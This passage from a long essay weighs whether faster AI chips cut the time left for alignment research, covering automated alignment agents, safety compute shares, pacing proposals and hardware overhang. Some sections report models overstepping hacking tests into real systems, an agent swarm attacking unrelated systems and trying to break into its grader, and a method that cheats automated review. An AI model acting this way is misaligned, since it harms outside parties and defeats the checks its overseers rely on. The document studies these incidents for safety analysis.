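The margin shrinks even in the last row, where alignment research fully keeps pace, because everything happens in less time. To keep the full 12 months, researchers would have to do all the work 1.36 times as fast, or do half of it 2.1 times as fast and the rest at the original speed.

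Nobody knows how long the alignment work will take. Suppose any length between two and six years is equally likely. Researchers then have a 50% chance of finishing before a capability that is 48 months away, but only a 30% chance if faster hardware means it is 38.6 months away. The earlier date makes no difference if the work takes one year, which is soon enough for either date, or ten years, which is too late for both. Faster hardware therefore does the most damage when the work would take about as long as the time available.

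### What holds alignment work up

Some alignment work needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra people or machines can't shorten. Observing how a model behaves over six months of use takes six months. Investigations can be slow too. On August 4, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had overstepped the limits of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out 80 days later, on October 23. It covered only nine transcripts, so a shortage of chips probably didn't cause the wait. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, the longest time horizon would have grown by about two thirds in those 80 days.

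Institutions also take serial time to build. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Turning its commitments into rules that inspectors can enforce would take longer, and faster chips won't speed up the negotiations.

Other work needs compute, including experiments on training methods, much of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and searches of records for misbehavior. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, dating from January. It then scanned 481 million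 transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) says that human researcher time still limits progress on known failures such as deception. Someone has to propose a fix, run the experiment, and check that the fix works in new situations without making the model less capable.

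Finally, outsiders need access to strong models and to information about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they were using internally. Access still varies a great deal. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment risks relied entirely on the company's own internal report, but METR also had extensive non-public data for its November review of automated research. Giving access also helped Anthropic, which discovered the missed transcripts while gathering material to share with METR.

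Better chips directly help only with alignment research that needs compute. They can also relieve the shortage of researchers if AI systems can do their work.

### AI systems that do alignment research

The best evidence that AI agents can do alignment research comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training). Each agent worked on one failure. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, and used the test scores to look for a better method.

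The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same tests, and their methods did worse. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start made no difference. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones.

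The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. The full paper describes the humans' contributions as "one-shot ideas", whereas the agents could see how a method scored and try again. The human researchers also averaged only 2.5 years in AI safety. A human team with a month and the same feedback might have done much better. But half an hour on one chip costs much less than a month of a human team's time. At half an hour per method, one chip can test 48 methods a day, and a chip twice as fast could test 96.

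This contradicts part of Bostrom's case for premise 4, which assumed that trial and error would help little with the control problem. Trial and error helps a lot with these ten failures, and better hardware makes it cheaper. It is much less certain that the same is true of the rest of alignment research, because few other parts of it have a score to improve.

Suppose that, in the four-year example, AI systems do half of the alignment work ten times as fast, cutting the total from 36 months to 19.8. The margin on the old hardware path rises from 12 months to 28. With faster chips, it is 19 months, even if the chips also speed up the automated half by another factor of 1.24. Automation therefore adds about 16 months to the margin, and the faster chips remove about nine. Better hardware doesn't speed up the half that people do, which makes up most of the remaining work.

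This assumes automation is equally advanced on both paths from the start, but AI systems become useful for alignment research only as they become more capable. Faster chips would bring both the useful systems and the dangerous ones sooner.

### How much compute goes to safety

Automated researchers need chips, so their output depends on how much compute companies give them. In September, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI systems used about 12%. These figures cover only about a week, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down.

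If the 6% share stays constant, safety researchers' compute doubles whenever the company's does. Premise 4 would then fail for any work that needs only compute. Because the share is small, Anthropic could also increase it without slowing its other research much. Raising it to 12% would take away about 6% of the compute used for everything else. If research effort responds to compute as it does in the earlier model of OpenAI, with an exponent of 0.67, other research would slow by about 4% while safety research sped up by 59%. Alignment research may well respond less, since so much of it has to wait for people. Still, raising the share could offset much of the effect of faster hardware, and a company could do it within weeks.

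Some people want companies to commit in advance to spending larger shares of their compute on safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies reach a quarter by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from a comparison with nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. Reactors are a poor guide to how much compute alignment research can use, but ptd's main aim is to get companies to make some specific commitment.

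Not all safety spending goes to research. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring helps catch a misaligned model but doesn't make the next one better aligned. If the overhead applied to all of a developer's work, it would cancel about six weeks of growth in training compute at the historical rate.

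In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to ask where extra compute for safety research should come from. The developer in the model divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time to learn, while taking it from customers doesn't change when those capabilities arrive.

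If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best Gan found for policies that also cut capability research. In this model, nearly all of the reduction in risk comes from giving safety research more compute rather than more time.

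That would be reassuring if it held in reality, because better chips provide more compute even though they leave less time. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it can't show what a long delay would achieve. The starting probabilities and the rate at which compute produces safety knowledge are also assumptions, and nobody has measured that rate.

### Checking the results

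If AI systems produce alignment research faster than people can check it, much of the speed is wasted, and the unchecked work may do harm. Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could lead a developer to release a misaligned model because of a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. This could happen even if the AI systems weren't sabotaging the work. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a set of tests would reveal a deceptive model is probably one of them.

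Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, give four reasons why such work is harder to check when AI systems do it:

- Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so a reviewer's experience with human colleagues is less useful.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate.
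- Agents that share weights, data and training methods may also share their mistakes.

The last point weakens the obvious remedy of having other AI systems do the checking. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain flaw 20% of the time. Five reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Five copies of one model that always make the same mistake would all miss it 20% of the time, so the other four would add nothing.

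Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose their tasks with it in mind. A public test shows whether a fix for jailbreaks works, so nobody has to rely on the agent's reasoning. Even so, the paper discusses a form of cheating in which a method secretly uses test data and passes the automated review.

A high score also doesn't prove that a model is aligned, because the most worrying failures may be ones that nobody knows how to test for. Developing those tests is fuzzy work, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models recently designed for them were useful. So for now, AI systems speed up the part of alignment research that is easiest to check. Premise 4 is much more plausible for the rest, where the need for human judgment limits how fast the work goes.

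Better AI might eventually help with the checking too. Bowkis and colleagues describe two leading approaches. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the good behavior generalizes to tasks they can't. The other is scalable oversight, which gives human supervisors tools, often other AI systems, to judge work they couldn't judge alone. Both approaches face new difficulties when applied to alignment research.

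### Who thinks time is short

METR's October review gives a reason to worry about the pace. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

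Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, the review was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers couldn't investigate the models themselves.

If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, that protection disappears as they improve. Developers need better alignment or safeguards in place before that happens, and faster hardware brings that deadline closer. This is the clearest current case of the problem in the four-year example, although nobody knows when the deadline will come or how long the work will take.

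Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for developers to slow the growth of capabilities for two reasons. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded its work.

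The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By that reckoning, losing nine months to faster hardware would cancel between three eighths and three quarters of the benefit.

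In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause and proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much time such measures would gain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
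|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the first row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Two months is close to the 2.4 months by which the faster chips in the earlier calculation could bring forward a milestone one year away. A strict waiting period might therefore roughly cancel a large, lasting acceleration in hardware, at least in the short term.

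In the same model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI systems helping, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14 days more harshly, comparing them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

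The harm from a hardware gain also depends on how much time alignment needs. Losing nine months could be decisive if Amodei is right that a year or two would make a great difference, but if Lifland is right, researchers are already so far behind that it would make their situation only slightly worse.

### Carlsmith on restraint

The writer Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is expressing personal views, gives the most general form of the argument for more time, which is that developers need time to make each generation of AI safe before they build the next. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", and so considers it very important to automate their work. But the amount of time available still matters even if AI systems do most or all of that work.

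A developer ahead of its rivals can get this time by "burning a lead", which means slowing down to work on safety until the others have almost caught up. Faster hardware shortens the lead. If a rival needs six months to catch up and everyone's progress becomes 1.24 times as fast, the rival needs only 4.8 months. Carlsmith also points out that competition may leave nobody with much of a lead.

Rivals could agree to slow down together. Carlsmith doubts the common assumption that such agreements must fail because each side gains by racing whatever the other does, and gives an example with two countries. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if both go slowly. If your rival is racing, you have a strong reason to race too. If your rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to your own risk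 of extinction, which could easily outweigh anything you gained by winning. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do.

The percentages are illustrative. Carlsmith notes that a government which doesn't believe in the danger will race anyway. International restraint could also concentrate power in too few hands or let authoritarian governments get ahead. Carlsmith still thinks people should try to gain the ability to slow AI down when safety requires it, and thinks even a limited or temporary slowdown could help a great deal. But Carlsmith disagrees with those who would give up technical safety research to campaign for restraint.

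### Are the last months worth the most?

Grace recorded the objection that safety work may go best shortly before advanced AI arrives and that losing earlier years matters little. Amodei's remark about 2023 supports this objection to premise 4. Faster chips might even help alignment researchers, provided the chips don't shorten the period when models are strong but not yet dangerous.

Another example, also with invented numbers, shows when this works. Suppose the next 48 months consist of 36 with weaker models and 12 with strong ones, and a month with strong models is worth three of the others to alignment research. The total is 36 + 3 × 12 = 72 units. Losing nine months from the early period removes 9 units, or 13%. Losing them from the last 12 months removes 27 units, or 38%. Chips that make everything 1.24 times as fast shorten the two periods by about 7 and 2.4 months, which removes 14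 units, or 20%. So a general speed-up still does harm even if time with strong models is worth far more than earlier time. A speed-up avoids that harm only if it comes early and then stops.

Early work was also more useful than the comparison with bacteria suggests. In 2026, Chen and colleagues' agents could improve their methods only because people had already built tests to score those methods. One test for jailbreaks dates from 2024, and one of the tests for privacy violations from 2023, when models were far weaker. Some of the work that strong models make possible therefore depends on work that people did before those models existed.

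But Amodei is probably right about the direction. Current models misbehave in ways that 2023 models couldn't, and researchers can learn from that. If so, each month lost to a hardware gain sets alignment research back more today than it would have three years ago. For the same reason, some people favor faster progress early on, hoping for a slower and safer approach to the most dangerous systems.

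## Could faster hardware now prevent a sharper jump later?

Some people who worry about AI still see a benefit in faster progress now, because it might slow progress during the most dangerous period. They fear the hardware overhang that Bostrom warned about. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines this as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Many such systems would then probably exist soon after the first. If the software came while the hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a while.

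Suppose one copy of a new system needs 1,000 H100s, and its developer can take over a tenth of the world's AI chips. With the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in early 2026, the developer could run 1,500 copies. If the same software arrived three years later, and the stock of chips had grown 2.5-fold a year, the developer could run more than 23,000.

### Chips, money and algorithms

People also use "compute overhang" in other ways, and *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends defining the term every time or avoiding it. When its author asked some friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that the hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers this definition useless because good enough methods could produce human-level AI with very little hardware. The author thinks it is better to ask how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs.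 One commenter was more interested in what happens after the first AGI, when AI systems might find algorithms that get far more intelligence out of the same compute.

An overhang can consist of chips that a new system could take over, money that could pay for a larger training run, or better algorithms that nobody has found yet. Developers can switch chips to a new model within days or weeks. Money takes longer to have an effect, because someone has to make the chips, power them and train a model for months. How soon better algorithms arrive depends on the pace of research, which could be very fast if AI does it.

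### The case for early progress

If the most capable models always need most of the available hardware, no single breakthrough can produce thousands of copies overnight. Altman made a version of this argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow "takeoff", the period in which the first AGI gives way to much more powerful systems. He thought shorter timelines seemed more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", which would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

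Commenters on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* weren't sure what Altman meant. One objected that if AGI came within a few years, developers wouldn't yet have pushed their spending to the limit, so they could still scale up a great deal. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both were right, but the first was describing an overhang in spending and the second an overhang in hardware. If AGI came early, there would be fewer cheap chips but more unspent money. At the time, the final training run of a leading model cost around $40 million, and the largest technology companies were worth around $1 trillion.

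The strength of Altman's argument also depends on why AGI takes longer. It is much stronger against stopping development than against slow, steady progress. Chips would accumulate if developers stopped for ten years and then resumed, whereas developers who worked steadily for those ten years would use new chips as they arrived, and the eventual AGI might need most of them.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture criticized the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that holding back useful training methods creates an overhang because people underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. Christiano replied in 2023 that making AI look a year more advanced now might plausibly bring the overall timeline forward by only half a year. He argued that investment, chip development and training new staff all take time, and that impressive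 AI speeds them up by less than a year.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more a late year is worth than an early one. Let a be the share of the early speed-up that remains at the end, and v the value of a late year relative to an early one. The speed-up costs one early year and returns 1 − a late years, so it breaks even when:

v × (1 − a) = 1

With Christiano's a of 0.5, a late year has to be worth twice as much as an early one. If a is 0.8, it has to be worth five times as much.

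Christiano thought late years were much more valuable than early ones, but still judged that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since around GPT-3, released in 2020. Conjecture put the turning point at about GPT-2. The half-year was a guess. Another commenter offered some evidence against it from a preliminary, unpublished look at data on AI and other technologies, which had found no sign that a large advance slows later progress. If that is true of AI, a is close to 1 and the lost time is not recovered later.

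### Why more chips don't help

Christiano's argument works for software because chips improve at their own pace and limit progress. If chips improve faster, they limit progress less.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and AI uses 20 of them, so a new system could expand AI's use fivefold. If better software attracts customers and AI's use rises to 80 units, a new system could expand it by only a quarter. If the supply doubles and AI still uses 20 units, a new system could expand its use tenfold. Extra chips reduce the overhang only if they make AI's use of compute grow faster than the supply. Even then, a new system could take over more chips in total than it could have without the extra ones.

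| What is in reserve | Effect of earlier software progress | Effect of more or better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI puts them to use sooner | A new system can take over more compute |
| Money | Investors spend it sooner | Buying more chips uses it up, but better chips make the rest go further |
| Better algorithms | Researchers find some of them sooner | Each later discovery has more compute to work with |

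The best argument for building data centers early is that heavy spending now leaves less room for a sudden increase later. A company that can afford to spend $100 billion a year on chips can scale up tenfold at short notice if it now spends $10 billion, but can only double if it already spends $50 billion. However, the chips bought early are then available to any new software. Better chips don't reduce the room for growth, because they multiply what both the current budget and the unspent money can buy.

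### Altman's chip plans

In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, pointed out that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about a year earlier. If human-level AI needs nearly as much compute as anyone can supply, a shortage of chips limits the speed of takeoff. Making compute cheaper removes that limit without necessarily improving our understanding of AI. Lovely predicted that Altman wouldn't raise $7 trillion, but in 2025 OpenAI secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion.

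Some readers disagreed. One imagined a world in which investors ignored AI for another 20 years while computing became 256 times cheaper. Hardware worth $7 trillion would then cost $27 billion, and somebody could suddenly build a very powerful system. The reader argued that new chips in the real world go straight into AI data centers, so developers can learn about failures as they scale up. But this argument compares Altman's plan with a world in which hardly anyone works on AI. The relevant comparison is with a world where OpenAI does the same research but fewer chips exist. The overhang would be smaller in that world.

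The same reader thought chips designed for today's models might not be able to run a very different and more dangerous one. This is possible, but chips are adaptable within the current approach, as OpenAI's quick work on Jalapeño showed.

Others argued more generally that an early, gradual takeoff is safer than a late, sudden one. Another reader replied that bringing AI forward doesn't always slow takeoff. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, AI would arrive sooner, but takeoff would last a day. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years, AI would arrive later, but takeoff would be no faster. Bringing AI forward slows takeoff only if something scarce still holds back the last steps. Most people who argue for an early takeoff think chips are what's scarce, and in that case relieving the chip shortage is the worst way to bring AI forward.

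Altman has since written that "the takeoff has started", according to TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*. If so, the 2023 argument mostly no longer applies, because it depends on giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it.

### Can early progress use up an overhang?

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that removing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. Conjecture says a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and that this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect.

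Conjecture also used a graph of exponential growth to argue that a small early gain can bring catastrophe much closer. A commenter pointed out that the "small" gain in the graph equaled a third to a half of the time remaining. Exponential growth doesn't increase the time saved. If capability doubles every six months, a discovery that doubles it today brings every later milestone forward by six months, whether it is one year away or ten. Conjecture said it meant the graph only to illustrate compounding.

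Conjecture's main point holds despite this criticism, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who had already accepted that early progress reduces the time available. They disagree about how much of that time is regained later. Another commenter concluded that using up an overhang would clearly be good if someone would eventually do it anyway and doing it early didn't speed up later progress, for example by attracting investment. Building better chips falls far short of the second condition, because companies use the chips for research and spend the profits on more chips.

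Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual but too quick for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large fraction of the world's compute might be clever enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand AIs to think much faster than humans. A data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI has plenty of room to become more efficient.

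The comparison with a light bulb shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how quickly it could happen. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a thousandfold gain would take more than six years. The threshold argument works only if AI can achieve that gain in a much shorter time. If AI can do that, early progress can't use up the overhang safely, because the first system capable of using it is already dangerous.

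Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that training a model takes far more compute than running a single copy, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies. This argument doesn't depend on thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Running a model takes about a third as much calculation per token as training it, so the chips could then process up to 450 billion tokens a day. That is enough for about 52,000 agents, each producing 100 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Still, even a model that needed every available chip for training would have thousands of copies soon afterward.

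### What follows a pause?

Overhang is also a common argument against pausing AI development. If developers stopped while chips improved, they might make up the lost progress in a rush once the pause ended. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, replies that a pause would slow chip improvements too. Chipmakers would expect fewer sales and invest less, and fewer people would enter the field. Any rush would also reduce researchers' time with powerful models only if it were faster than the gradual progress it replaced.

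A commenter calculated how much effective compute could grow by the end of a three-year pause on the largest training runs. Three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much compute per dollar. Algorithms would improve by another factor of 64, and budgets would double each year, growing by a factor of 8. The total is 64 × 64 × 8, or about 32,000 times as much effective compute.

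Recent trends give a much lower figure. Over three years, compute per dollar would grow 3.3-fold at 49% a year, and algorithms would improve 27-fold at threefold a year. With the commenter's eightfold growth in budgets, effective compute would be about 700 times higher. Without a pause, it would have grown almost 2,000-fold in that time, at the rates used earlier for training compute and algorithms. So developers wouldn't catch up fully even if the pause slowed nothing else. But a 700-fold increase would be abrupt if it happened within months. The reply about lower demand is only partly convincing, because companies would still want chips to run existing models.

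A short wait creates little overhang. During Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, training compute would grow by 26% to 42% at its historical rate. A pause in chip production would add nothing to the stock of chips. One commenter preferred delaying chip factories for a similar reason, because five years of lost factory construction would take longer to make up than lost work on software.

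In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) searched a database with 135 entries and another set of 21 case studies for a steady trend that paused because of an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back toward the trend. None of the several hundred graphs clearly fit this pattern.

Land speed records came closest to showing such a jump. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to the earlier trend before progress stalled again.

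Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Fiber-optic cables improved rapidly after a pause, but the pause occurred because the next design needed three changes at once. Alcohol consumption in the United States was lower after Prohibition than before it, but Heninger found no usable data on production costs. A reader suggested warships, because the United States built a huge fleet after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed. The tonnage figures were unreliable, and World War II explains most of the building.

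Heninger concludes that overhang is possible but shouldn't be the default expectation. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. Investors and staff also move to other fields during a ban.

The search is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Only technologies whose development was interrupted from outside while their inputs kept improving can show what follows such a pause, and there were apparently few of them. A comment on AI Impacts' blog adds that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper even during a pause. AI's own history may be a closer match. Moravec described thirty years in which computers improved but AI programs got no extra computing power. This left a real overhang,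 which people took years to use up.

### Overhangs in 2026

Few AI chips are idle now, although OpenAI may have had some to spare earlier in the year. Heavy use makes chips more expensive to divert, but companies can still move busy chips to new work within a week, as OpenAI did in August. The leading developers also use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so a company with a much better model could expand its compute several times over if it could buy or rent chips from others.

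Much less spare money is available for scaling up AI than when Altman wrote his 2023 post. A company worth $1 trillion could easily have paid a hundred times the $40 million that training runs cost then. By 2026, the largest technology companies were on course to spend about $700 billion a year on capital projects, leaving little cash to spare. Another tenfold increase would bring spending to $7 trillion a year, and factories and power grids couldn't expand quickly enough to support it.

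That probably leaves better algorithms as the largest overhang. The pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so developers can evidently still get much more out of the chips they have. Nobody will know how much more until someone finds the algorithms. Faster hardware now would make the jump from such a discovery larger. If the discovery made training ten times as efficient, a developer with twice as many chips would end up with twice as much effective compute and could run twice as many copies of the resulting model.

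## What would have to be measured?

A short formula connects better chips to the alignment work that researchers lose:

months of work lost = M × log₂(1 + P × (H − 1)) − S

- H is how many times as much compute a dollar buys as people had expected.
- P is pass-through, the share of the improvement that turns into extra compute for developers.
- M is how many months sooner dangerous capabilities arrive for each doubling of that compute.
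- S is the extra alignment work that better chips make possible, in months of work at the old pace.

Suppose a new chip unexpectedly doubles performance for the same money, and the pass-through is 60%. Developers then get 1.6 times as much compute, which the logarithm converts to 0.68 of a doubling. If each doubling brings dangerous capabilities forward by 3.3 months, they arrive 2.2 months sooner. If they were 24 months away, researchers now have 21.8 months. If the chip also makes alignment research 5% faster, researchers get 1.1 months of extra work done in that time, so they lose a little over one month overall. A speed-up of just over 10% would cancel the loss.

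| Quantity | Data that exist | Data that are missing | Who has the missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware gain (H) | Chip specifications, estimates of performance per dollar | Dated forecasts of chip performance | Chipmakers and large buyers, in their plans |
| Pass-through (P) | Estimates of chip sales and prices | What each developer paid, and when its chips started work | AI companies and cloud providers |
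| Months per doubling (M) | Scaling laws, time horizons, two companies' loss curves | Results from research with more compute and nothing else changed | AI companies have some, but most would need new experiments |
| Alignment speed-up (S) | Scores on known failures, one week of Anthropic's compute use | Any general measure of progress | Nobody |

Chip performance is fairly easy to measure, but H compares it with expectations, and past trends give conflicting baselines. Grace (2017) found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years (an improvement of 78% a year), but that this now seemed to take about twelve years (21% a year). AI chips have recently improved by 49% a year, which would disappoint someone who expected the first rate and surprise someone who expected the second. A yearly survey of chip buyers, recording how much computing they expect a dollar to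 buy in two years, would provide a baseline cheaply.

Pass-through also depends on what a developer would have bought if the new chip hadn't existed. Budgets written before the chip's price was known would be the best evidence, and companies have those in their files.

### Giving teams different amounts of compute

A randomized trial would be the most direct way to learn how much research depends on compute. The organizers would recruit teams of similar experience, give some four times as much compute as the others, and have them all work on the same problem for three months. They would then apply each team's best method to a larger model that no team had enough compute to train, and measure the improvement. The trial would also show whether researchers with less compute choose methods that fail at scale.

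The trial would need many teams, because some researchers are much better than others. Suppose teams' results typically differ from the average by a factor of two, and research effort rises with the square root of compute. A trial that doubled compute would then need about 63 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial that quadrupled compute would need about 16 in each group.

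AI agents would be cheaper, since copies of the same agent start with the same skills. But success on a public problem may not carry over to a leading company's methods, which are already highly optimized. In its July study of research costs, METR (2026) warns that the problems in existing tests often don't reflect research at the frontier. Most of these tests also lack human scores for comparison, or have them only for 8 or 40 hours of work.

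Asking the teams how much the compute helped would be a poor substitute for measuring their results. METR (2026) notes in a survey on AI use that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their time on tasks by 40 percentage points on average.

Some of the teams in the trial should work on alignment. If four times the compute doubled capability teams' output but raised alignment teams' output by only a fifth, that would be the first direct support for premise 4. The trial's main weakness would be that it could include only alignment problems with a clear score, which are probably the ones where compute helps most.

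### Comparing companies as new chips arrive

Companies get a new generation of chips at different times, so researchers could compare those that have it with those still waiting. Suppose one company's score on a capability index had been rising by 1.0 points a month, and rises by 1.6 points a month after it starts using the new chips. Over the same period, the rate at a company still waiting goes from 1.0 to 1.4. Whatever sped up the second company probably sped up the first too, so the chips might explain the remaining 0.2 points a month.

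This design needs no experiment, but only a handful of companies develop leading models, and each changes many things at once. nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times because they expanded reinforcement learning at different times. If new chips had arrived in those same months, anyone making this comparison would have attributed the whole speed-up to the chips.

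Delivery dates can also mislead. If gw is right that OpenAI had compute it couldn't use well until 2026, some of the benefit came long after the chips arrived, so the study would need to record when companies began using their chips well. The richest companies also tend to get new chips first, and they might have improved faster anyway. Delays unrelated to a company's research, such as a late electrical transformer at one data center, would allow a fairer comparison.

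### Training each year's recipe at several scales

Researchers could repeat the experiment by Patel and Han every year, training models at several scales with that year's best published recipe and dataset. If a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale, it would have been useful even on slower hardware. If the saving grows with scale, part of the gain depended on having more compute.

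Patel and Han's largest runs each used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed can do in about seven hours. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²² FLOP would cost about $17,500 and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about $1.75 million. Training one recipe from each of seven years at 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around $12 million, which a government could easily afford.

For a fair test, researchers would need time to adapt the old recipes to the new scale. METR (2025), defining effective compute for a survey of forecasters, imagined a team that had about three months to adapt older algorithms to extra compute, and the same period would work here. The main weakness is that published recipes may differ from those the leading companies use. The later stages of training would need a separate study, and the results wouldn't show how much experiment compute researchers had used to find each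 method.

### What companies could publish

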